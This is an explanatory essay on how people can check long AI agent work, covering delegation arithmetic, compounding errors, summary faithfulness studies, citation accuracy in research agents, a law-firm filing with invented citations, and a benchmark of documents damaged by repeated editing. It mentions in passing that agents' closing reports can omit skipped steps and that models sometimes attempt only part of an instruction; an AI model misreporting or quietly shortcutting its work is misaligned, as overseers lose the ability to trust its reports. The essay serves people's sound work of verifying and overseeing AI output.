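# Checking long, multi-step AI work: why a summary is easy to verify and a long process is not

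## What it takes to check a piece of work

Verification means deciding whether a piece of work is good enough to accept. This is a small job for a chatbot's two-sentence answer, but a larger one for work done by an agent. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result, sometimes for thousands of steps before it returns anything. The software around the model, called the harness, provides tools such as a file browser or a command line, maintains the context (the text the model can use) and controls when a run ends.

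Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to reconcile a year's 1,200 invoices with twelve bank statements. The agent opens each invoice, notes the supplier, date and amount, looks for a matching payment, and then returns a spreadsheet with a list of discrepancies. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with every action, observation and piece of written reasoning in order. It might fill several hundred pages, although the owner wanted only the spreadsheet.

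She can do an outcome check, which looks only at the finished result. For example, she can check whether the matched payments add up to what left the bank account. This takes minutes and catches many mistakes, but two mistakes of equal size in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Or she can do a process check, which looks at the steps that led to the result. Suppose the agent read 04/03 on an early invoice as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April, and kept reading that supplier's dates the same way. Nothing crashes and no total changes. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no visible sign when it happens, but the trajectory records where it came in. It is also the decisive error if correcting it would have made a failed run succeed and no earlier correction would have.

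Reading several hundred pages saves little time, so most checks cover only a sample, a checkpoint, a test suite or a list of criteria. The owner might redo forty invoices by hand, picked at random. If twelve of the 1,200 entries are wrong, she will miss all twelve about two times in three. She will miss the date mistake only about three times in a hundred if it runs through a hundred invoices from one supplier. How useful a sample is depends on how the errors are distributed, which she doesn't know beforehand.

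The verification cost is the time, money and expertise it takes to reach a decision. Expertise is the easiest to forget, but a person who can't read accounts can't check them, however much time or money they have.

### When checking is easier than doing

Delegation rests on an old assumption that recognising a good answer takes less work than finding one. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) made this assumption explicit for AI and gave sudoku as a prime example. A solver may spend half an hour trying out digits. A checker can verify the finished grid without knowing how it was solved, by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits one to nine and that the printed clues are unchanged.

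By contrast, a long factual report is slow to check. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. If a forty-page report makes 300 factual claims and each takes five minutes to trace to a source, checking them all takes 25 hours, while a model can write the report in minutes. Tracing the claims can show that they are true, but not whether the report omits an important fact.

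Many tasks fall in between. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, where following another person's code is as slow as writing one's own. He seems too generous when he gives Instagram as an example of easily checked work, writing that any layperson can quickly verify that such a website works. A layperson can check what a visitor sees, but clicking around won't show whether the site stores passwords safely, because that depends on how it handles every request anyone might send, including hostile ones.

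Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He wrote the list to explain which tasks AI developers can train models to do, and the properties about running many checks and ranking solutions matter mostly for training. For a person with one piece of work on the desk, the sudoku points to a slightly different set of conditions:

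- There is a complete and settled standard for what counts as good.
- The result itself holds everything the checker needs, so that nobody has to go out into the world or back through the trajectory.
- The check splits into small parts, and the parts together decide the whole.
- Work that passes really is good, and work that fails really is bad.

The factual report fails the second condition and, because of omissions, the third. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, separates properties that human judgement settles, such as whether a joke is funny, from properties that depend on facts outside the work, and expects the latter to take a lot of effort to check. He counts sudokus and formal mathematical proofs that a computer can check among the cases that take little effort. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to dividing tasks into easy and hard to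 verify, because the hard ones are hard for different reasons, and the effort of checking is only one of them.

Work done in advance can also make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. The firm's owner could ask each supplier for a statement of the year's total, then compare eighty totals instead of 1,200 invoices. This preparation still takes effort, so it is most worthwhile when it can be reused to check many attempts.

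### The cost of delegating

Whether any of this saves time is a matter of arithmetic. Let H be the time a person needs to do the task alone, V the time to check the agent's version, and p the chance that the agent's version is good. Assume for now that the check is perfectly reliable, and that the person does the task from scratch whenever the work fails. The person always pays V, and pays H as well in the share of cases that fail:

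expected time = V + (1 − p)H

If a task takes a person eight hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time, a two-hour check brings the average total to 2 + 4 = 6 hours, because the person has to redo the task half the time. That saves two hours. With a five-hour check, the average total is nine hours, one more than doing the task without the agent. The break-even point is a four-hour check. In general, delegation saves time only when V < p × H, where V is the checking time, p is the agent's success rate and H is the time the person needs to do the task.

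In *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this calculation on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and experts needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the humans did, but the speedup fell to 1.12 times once the researchers counted the time spent reviewing the attempts and redoing those that experts had not preferred to the human version. By the break-even rule, a model that needs 109 minutes of review must succeed at least 27% of the time. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5%, so using it would have taken longer than having professionals do the work themselves.

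These models date from 2025, and p has risen since. Mollick (2026), in *Management as AI superpower*, cites a rate of 72% for GPT-5.2 on the same tasks, but that rate counts ties as successes, unlike the 39% for GPT-5. For a seven-hour task with one hour of checking, he puts the saving at three hours, while the formula gives four. With the 109 minutes of checking that Patwardhan and colleagues measured, the formula gives about three, so the result is quite sensitive to how long the expert spends checking.

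When p is low, asking the agent to try again helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because attempts at the same task tend to fail together. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected time would fall towards V/p, or four hours in the example with the two-hour check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. On the tasks it always failed, a second attempt would only add another round of checking.

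The assumption of a perfect check has to go too. A false acceptance passes bad work, and a false rejection fails good work. Let a be the share of bad work that the check passes, r the share of good work that it fails, and L the time it eventually costs to put right a bad piece of work that got through. Then

expected time = V + [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pr]H + (1 − p)aL

If the two-hour check on the eight-hour task misses one bad result in five and never rejects a good one, the time spent checking and redoing work falls from 6 hours to 5.2, because less work is sent back. That saving leaves out the harm from missed errors, which adds a tenth of L in the last term. If a missed error takes more than 28 hours to put right, the owner would have saved time by reconciling the invoices herself, and one wrong tax return could take that long. False rejections matter less in this example, where rejecting one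 good result in ten adds 24 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that their calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes. When they asked other experts to re-rate the cases GPT-5 had lost, roughly 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version, so the formula overstates the loss from failures that a busy person would have used anyway. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's version was better. Some of the original failures may therefore have been false rejections, and the true p is hard to determine when experts disagree this often.

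Few organisations record L. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu have built an economic model around the gap between cheap production and slow checking. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that they expect competition to push firms into using work that nobody has fully checked, with the risk building up unnoticed.

### How small errors add up

So far p has been a single number. For a task of many steps there is a simple account of where it comes from. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with chance q, then

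success = qⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a hundred steps all succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. At that same rate, a year's 1,200 invoices are all reconciled correctly only 30% of the time. Small improvements per step also make much longer tasks feasible, as Sinha and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent with a per-step success rate of q can complete ln(s)/ln(q) steps with an overall success rate of s. For even odds of success, that is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times longer.

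All of this assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. It also assumes that the result depends on every step, and that neither the agent, the harness, nor a human observer corrects any mistakes.

The invoice example casts doubt on each of these premises. The misread date was one error that affected every bill from the same supplier. Accidentally opening an invoice twice does no harm to the spreadsheet. And if a total doesn't match the bank statement, the agent may go back to find out why. Sinha and colleagues state the premises openly, but found in their own experiments that models' accuracy per step varies and that models sometimes correct their mistakes. Repeated document editing also departs from the premises, because the rate of serious errors falls over the rounds. The formula is best used as a baseline, and real work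 departs from it by different amounts and in different directions.

### Time horizon

Counting steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length, since one agent may take a single step where another takes ten. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses human time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR times human experts on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses the chosen rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than the human.

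A large amount of work doesn't make a task long in this sense if the work can be split up. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. The invoice work can only partly be split this way. Several people could read off the amounts at the same time, but deciding which of three part-payments settles which bill depends on the matches made so far.

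Time horizons are also limited by the need for easy checking, since METR built its suite from tasks that software can score. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. One such task was to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

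Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to minutes instead of steps, assuming that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. An agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should also be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio fairly close to the prediction.

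Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. This could happen if an agent gets better at the task as it works, or repairs its early mistakes. But Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't establish that the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that an agent gets through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Agents then succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were the same for all tasks, they would succeed at 36% of two-hour tasks, but with this mixture they succeed at 45%. The risk seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

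Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If the risk is constant within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, again 45% in the example. If they both succeed more often than that, the risk is rising. On METR's older data, Zhao found signs of a rising risk for all five frontier models, under assumptions that the data can't confirm. On the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. The pattern could also mean that human time is only a loose guide to difficulty. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to watch agents do the same task at several lengths.

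## Checking a summary against its source

A summary of a single document is among the easiest kinds of AI work to check. Its sentences hardly depend on one another, so a mistake in one doesn't make the others wrong. The standard is also fairly settled: every statement should be true to the document, and nothing important should be missing.

### Claim by claim

Suppose the owner of the firm with the 1,200 invoices receives a surveyor's 2,500-word memo about her warehouse lease and asks a model to summarise it. One sentence of the summary reads: "The surveyor recommends a five-year renewal because the rent is lower than at either alternative site."

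She first splits the sentence into four claims that each make sense on their own: the surveyor recommends renewing, the renewal is for five years, the rent is lower than at both other sites, and the low rent is the reason for the recommendation. Then she looks for the passage behind each claim and marks the claim as supported or not. The first three are in the memo, but the fourth is unsupported because the surveyor's reason is the cost of moving the machinery. She could easily have missed this by reading the sentence as a whole, because nearly everything in it appears in the memo.

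The last step is to look for what the summary left out. The ninth paragraph of the memo has a deadline: the right to renew lapses unless the landlord hears from her by 30 June. Nothing in the summary points to that paragraph, so she could trace every claim to its source without seeing it. To find the omission, she has to read the whole memo and decide what matters to her. She may also have to read the whole memo to establish that a claim was invented, because one passage is enough to show that the memo supports a claim, but any passage she hasn't read might support it.

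A summary is quick to check when its source is short and at hand. At 240 words a minute, the memo takes about ten minutes to read, while a 100,000-word book takes about seven hours, even if its summary is as short as the memo's.

### Summaries built from summaries

OpenAI faced this problem when it tried to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels using human feedback. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. If checking a summary takes 12 hours and writing one takes 13, both including the reading, the model must succeed about 92% of the time under the break-even rule.

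The researchers therefore divided the work. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained, usually after four rounds. People wrote example summaries and picked the better of two attempts, one small task at a time. They needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it.

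At every level, the labelers judged a summary only against the text the model had received for that task. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, where a man asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

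At the next level up, the marriage proposal is part of the input. A summary that repeats it is faithful to that input, and a careful judge who reads only the input will pass it, because the evidence against the proposal is in the novel. Omissions go unnoticed in the same way, since a detail that the model leaves out at the lowest level is missing from everything the later judges read. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of growing love or resentment, which are each too slight for a chapter summary but together make up a main theme of a book.

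The scores fit this account. Summaries of whole books got significantly lower ratings than summaries at any single level, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next. By the compounding formula, if each round garbles one fact in twenty, every judge sees work that is 95% accurate, but only 81% of the facts are still correct after four rounds. The best model's book summaries scored well below human-written ones on average, and just over 5% of them received a six on a seven-point scale. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

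A reader who doubts a particular fact can use the intermediate summaries to trace it, level by level, to the original passage. But the reader has to doubt it first, and a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel doesn't seem suspicious. Wu and colleagues say that letting labelers consult the book might have helped. They decided against it because their models could take in only a limited amount of text and it would have complicated the labelers' task.

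### Readers who already knew the books

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, so nobody had to read a novel just to check its summary. Fourteen readers chose 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024, recent enough that they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarised the novels, again by merging summaries of parts, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers, who could search the full text, marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave their reasons, and quoted evidence where they could. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

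Each reader needed about 11 hours to check the five summaries of one book, not counting the time spent reading the book. That is about five and a half minutes per claim, including time spent writing comments. The checking cost $40 per summary. Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims marked faithful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo reached 78%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 72% and Mixtral 69%. Even the best rate leaves about two claims per summary that the book doesn't fully support, and only five of the 130 summaries had no faults in their claims.

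Refuting half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning. Others concerned events that never happen. In one summary, a mother discovers that a character called June has sold her daughter's manuscript, and she confronts June. The reader rejected the claim because the mother never confronts June, which a person knows from having read the whole book.

Omissions were common even in the more accurate summaries. Readers complained of missing information in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were equally faithful, but readers found omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Checking only the summaries' claims would not have revealed this difference. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers based them on open-ended comments and readers may not have mentioned every omission.

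Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could do the checking. They scored each model's ability to spot unfaithful claims from 0 to 1, where a high score requires catching most of the unfaithful claims with few false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 when given the quotations human readers had picked out and 0.39 when given the whole book. Claude 3 Opus did best, scoring 0.58 with the whole book, but the researchers considered even that too unreliable to use. These models date from early 2024 and newer ones would probably do better, but the gain from reading the whole book suggests that selected passages often aren't enough to judge a claim.

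### Research reports and their citations

Deep research systems are agents that search the web and write a long report with citations. A citation should make a claim quicker to check, because it shows the reader where to look. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how far readers can rely on these citations in *Cited but Not Verified*, using 14 models and 130 research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim.

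For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A reader who checks only that a link works and the page is relevant would therefore miss most of the bad citations.

Two of the models produced a smaller share of supported claims when they were allowed more tool calls, such as searches and page visits. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 calls to 150, the share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, while the links stayed as good as before.

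The grading behind these figures may have been too strict. A judge model, calibrated by hand on 50 to 100 of its verdicts, graded the claims and failed any it was uncertain about. A citation at the end of a passage was also treated as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failures may be sentences that had no citation of their own.

Other measured error rates are higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from the DeepResearch Bench benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. The measurements use different questions, systems and definitions, so no single error rate applies, but at any of these rates a long report is likely to contain several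 bad citations.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that readers can't verify 10–20% of claims from their citations. According to one report, the UK competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the cited government page gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys as $35 billion, but the researchers confirmed in a web archive that the page it cited had never existed. A checker therefore has to open the cited page and find the relevant passage.

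Many of these systems also build summaries from summaries. One agent condenses web pages, another turns the results into notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They sampled sentences from each agent in three open-source systems and had a judge model compare each sentence with the material the agent had received. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

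Agents that summarised one document at a time were the most accurate. In one system, GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, made mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences it wrote this way. In another, an agent that summarised all the pages returned by a search made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

Like Wu's labelers, the judge saw only one level at a time. But Hirsch and colleagues traced each faulty sentence in the final report back through the levels to the agent that had introduced the fault. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the faults came from the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of those were statements that nothing in its input supported, and the rest were citation mistakes. These percentages are approximate, because the judge's labels matched human annotators' labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences.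 When the researchers gave the orchestrator original snippets instead of another agent's notes, and told it to avoid uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points.

None of this covers omissions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, and to the reliability of the source. Even a complete audit of that chain would start from the claims in the report, so it would miss what the report left out. The owner can look for omissions by reading her whole memo, which takes ten minutes. Nobody can read the whole web, so finding a research report's omissions takes someone who already knows the subject.

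### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

A quick check helps only if someone does it. A lawyer with a case database can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists and what the court wrote. On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell's own list of the errors ran to three pages and around three dozen entries, according to a New York Times article carried by The Star, *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

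The firm already had rules against this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the apology letter from Andrew Dietderich, the partner who led the firm's restructuring practice. Lawyers there must complete training before using AI tools, and the office manual requires them to check every AI-generated citation independently. Dietderich wrote that nobody had followed the AI policy for this motion, and that the firm's separate review of legal citations had missed the invented ones. The review had also missed errors that seem to have been at least partly human.

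In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses the filing to illustrate the "verification tax", his name for the effort of checking AI output. Even if the motion had cited sixty authorities, checking them at five minutes each would have taken only five hours. Unlike most readers of summaries, Boies Schiller was an opponent, and it had a strong reason to check because every false citation weakened the other side's case.

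Mukunda (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a database of similar court incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Some of that growth may come from people looking harder, and the database only includes incidents that somebody noticed.

### The agent's closing report

At the end of a long run, an agent usually writes a short report on what it did. For the invoice job, it might write, "I processed all 1,200 invoices, checked the totals against all twelve bank statements and found no unexplained differences." This report is also a summary, and its source is the trajectory. The owner can tell from the report alone whether it is clear and consistent, but she can't verify any of its claims.

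She can check the report claim by claim, as she did with the memo. For the bank statements, she searches the trajectory for the twelve comparisons, which takes a few minutes. If she finds only eleven, the claim is false. Omissions again take longer to find. The agent may have skipped an unreadable scan, or guessed which of three part-payments settled a bill, without mentioning it in the report. To find out, she would have to read the whole trajectory, which takes more than eight hours if it runs to 120,000 words. In research done by agents, the logs have contained evidence of faults that did not appear in the finished papers.

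The agent may not have had the full record either. On a long run, the harness often shortens the earlier context to make room, so the agent writes its report partly from summaries of its own work. Hirsch and colleagues list this as one of the points where information can get lost. The report then has the same weakness as the top level of OpenAI's book summaries, which was also written from earlier summaries.

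Even a report that matches the trajectory in every detail can describe bad work. The agent that read 04/03 as 4 March recorded 4 March in its notes, and a faithful report would repeat that date. To catch this mistake, the owner has to check the supplier's invoice and know whether that supplier writes the day or the month first.

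## Documents edited twenty times in a row

A reader who doubts a summary can compare it with the source, but an edit replaces the source. Suppose the firm's owner asks a model to make a series of changes to her reconciled ledger over several months. It splits the entries by category for the accountant, merges them again, and later converts the amounts to euros. Each request starts from the file that the previous one produced, so if the model damages an entry in March, the April edits start from the damaged version.

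Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage builds up when a document is edited repeatedly. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments, each built around a real document. The environments cover 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, recipes and Python code.

### There and back again

To grade an edit, someone normally has to produce the correct result by hand. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Then a fresh session of the same model, with no memory of the split, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers can count any difference as damage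 without working out what the split files should have looked like.

Some edits destroy information needed to undo them. Sorting a list, for example, loses its original order, so the instruction also requires the model to save that order in a separate file.

A relay is ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each round trip starts from the document that the last one returned. Each environment has about seven edits on average, so most relays use some edits twice. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model also receives distractor files, which are on a related topic but aren't needed for the edit. For the Hack Club ledger, they include the organisation's expense reimbursement policy.

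For each field, the researchers wrote a parser, which turns the document into structured data, and a scoring function, which compares the result with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it considerably. The researchers tested each scoring function by deleting parts of a document and confirming that the score fell at least in proportion.

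The method misses some mistakes. If the model puts a train ticket in the file for office supplies, merging the files by date returns the ticket to its proper place, and the score is perfect even though the accountant would have received a wrong file. A model can also score well by doing less than it was told, because a simpler edit is easier to undo. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify about 12,400 steps, and it judged that the models had attempted only part of the instruction in about one step in six. The scores measure how well a document survives editing, so the edits themselves may be worse than the scores suggest.

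### What was left after twenty interactions

All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, the documents scored an average of 80.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% with Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5% with GPT 5.4. The average loss across all the models was about half.

The researchers called a model ready for a field if its documents still scored at least 98% at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field in which most models met it (17 of 19). Models generally did less damage to documents with a repetitive, formal structure than to ordinary prose. Someone who has seen a model edit code reliably for months therefore knows little about how well it will edit a recipe or a ledger.

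A short trial doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do over a longer one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten.

The researchers then varied the conditions, mostly with GPT models. Document size had the largest effect. In a separate test with list-like documents from five fields, GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% on documents of 10,000. At 25 tokens a line, the owner's 1,200 invoices would be 30,000 tokens, three times the largest size tested. Laban and colleagues write that size and the number of interactions compound multiplicatively, which seems too strong. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. The effect of size grew, but if every round trip had added another 0.7 points of loss, it would have reached seven points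 after ten.

Removing the distractor files barely changed GPT 5.4's score after one round trip (from 94.3% to 94.7%) but raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. In relays of 100 interactions, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60%.

Giving the models tools didn't improve their results. In the main experiment, the model had to write out the changed files in full, so it could garble any line. The researchers also built a basic harness in which four GPT models could read, write and delete files and run Python code. A model could then change one line with a short program and leave the rest alone. All four did worse with the harness, by six points on average and by three for GPT 5.4. They had to take in two to five times as much text, and they still wrote out many files without using code. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10%. The researchers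 had left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the harness was less useful here than it would be in some offices.

### Most rounds look fine

The average score falls by two or three points per round trip, but the loss is uneven within individual relays. In most round trips the document comes back nearly intact, and in a few it loses 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures account for at least 80% of the damage for every model, and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

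Few documents actually scored near Gemini's average of 80.9%. In 62% of its relays, there was no critical failure. Relays with at least one critical failure lost about 50 points to such failures, while smaller losses averaged only about three points across all relays. An owner who has had six good results from Gemini will probably find the seventh fine too, but occasionally it will be ruined rather than slightly damaged.

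She may not notice when it is ruined. With the weaker models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, 70–73% of the damage was missing content, which she might spot because the file gets shorter. With the stronger models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, only 22–27% was missing content. The rest was still there but wrong, such as an altered amount or an invented detail. Counting the entries after every edit is quick and would have caught most of the weaker models' damage, but little of the stronger models' damage.

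Most of the damage also remained at the end. For Gemini, the drops in score added up to 22.2 points per relay, and the documents ended 19.1 points below the originals, so later rounds restored only about three points. Damage can also prevent later edits. GPT 5.4 classified about 8% of the steps in the lowest-scoring round trips as impossible to carry out, because earlier errors had removed what the instruction referred to.

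### Does the risk compound?

The relays offer a direct test of the compounding formula. With a chance h of a critical failure in each round trip, it puts the chance of at least one in ten at

1 − (1 − h)¹⁰

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip of 6.5% of its relays. The formula then gives 49% for ten round trips, but the observed figure was 38.1%. The formula is much further off for the next two models.

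| Model | Critical failure in the first round trip | Formula for ten round trips | Observed after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |

One likely reason is that some documents are harder than others, as in Zhao's mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose Gemini has a 1% chance of a critical failure in each round trip on half of the documents, and a 12% chance on the other half. The average in the first round trip is 6.5%, as observed. After ten round trips, about 10% of the easy documents and 72% of the hard ones have had a critical failure, or 41% overall. New failures become less frequent over time because the documents that are still undamaged are mostly the easy ones.

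Repeating the same edit can do less damage than making varied ones. A model that gets through an edit once will often get through it again, and an edit that has already destroyed something can't destroy it a second time. Laban and colleagues ran relays in which the model repeated a single edit and its inverse ten times. GPT 5.4 ended at 87%, compared with 67% when it made varied edits to the same documents. The two scores had been almost equal after the first round trip.

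The timing of Gemini's failures suggests that its failure rate fell because the edits began to repeat. After six round trips, 32% of the relays had had a critical failure, close to the 33% the formula gives. In the last four round trips, only another 6% of relays had their first critical failure, compared with the formula's 16%. Each environment has about seven edits, so this is roughly when they start to repeat. If documents differed as much as in the example above, the rate should have begun to fall earlier. For Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, it fell from the second round trip on, so both explanations probably apply to them.

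If repetition lowered the rate, a person who makes ten different requests can expect more damage than the relays showed, and the formula's 49% may be closer to the truth for Gemini than the observed 38%. Laban and colleagues also expect that ten different edits per document would have caused larger losses.

### Inspecting rounds at random

Suppose the owner has saved the ledger after each of ten rounds, and one round did serious damage. If she picks three rounds at random and compares the ledger before and after each, she has a 30% chance of including the bad round. To reach 90%, she would have to inspect nine.

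Three clean inspections shouldn't reassure her much. Suppose 38% of ledgers have each been damaged in one round, which roughly matches Gemini. Of 1,000 ledgers, 380 are damaged, and three random inspections would miss the damage in 266 of them. Those 266 pass along with the 620 undamaged ledgers, so 30% of the 886 that pass are damaged. Three clean inspections therefore lower the chance that her ledger is damaged from 38% to 30%.

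Comparing the current ledger with the original once works much better. It finds any damage that persists, whichever round caused it, and takes a third of the work. She doesn't have to compare every entry. If the bad round corrupted a fifth of the entries, a random sample of ten from the current ledger has an 89% chance of including at least one corrupted entry. If it corrupted a tenth, a sample of twenty has an 88% chance. Few rounds have critical failures, but those failures usually affect a large part of the document, so it is better to sample entries than rounds.

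If she finds damage, she can use the saved versions to locate the bad round in three or four more comparisons. She first checks the version after round five. If it is sound, the damage came later, and if not, it came in the first five rounds. She then halves the remaining range and repeats. This works only if the damage persists, as it mostly did in the relays, and if she kept the old versions instead of letting the model overwrite the file.

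### Where to put the checkpoints

A single comparison at the end finds the damage, but by then later edits have built on it. At a checkpoint, the reviewer compares the document with an earlier version and, if the document is sound, saves it as a version to return to. Adding checkpoints means more comparing but leaves less work to redo when an edit causes damage.

Let h be the chance of serious damage in a round, c the minutes a comparison takes, w the minutes needed to redo a round, and k the number of rounds between checkpoints. The comparison costs c/k minutes per round. The chance that something went wrong since the last checkpoint is roughly hk, in which case she redoes all k rounds. Averaged over the rounds, this gives

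cost per round = c/k + hkw

Checking and redoing work take the least time when k = √(c/(hw)). If a comparison takes 15 minutes and redoing a round takes ten, she should compare about every five rounds with Gemini's 6.5% and about every three with GPT 5.4's 13.9%. If a program can do the comparison in a minute, the best interval for Gemini is close to one, so she should run it after every edit. These figures are only a guide, since the approximation gets worse as k grows and her ledger isn't one of the benchmark's documents.

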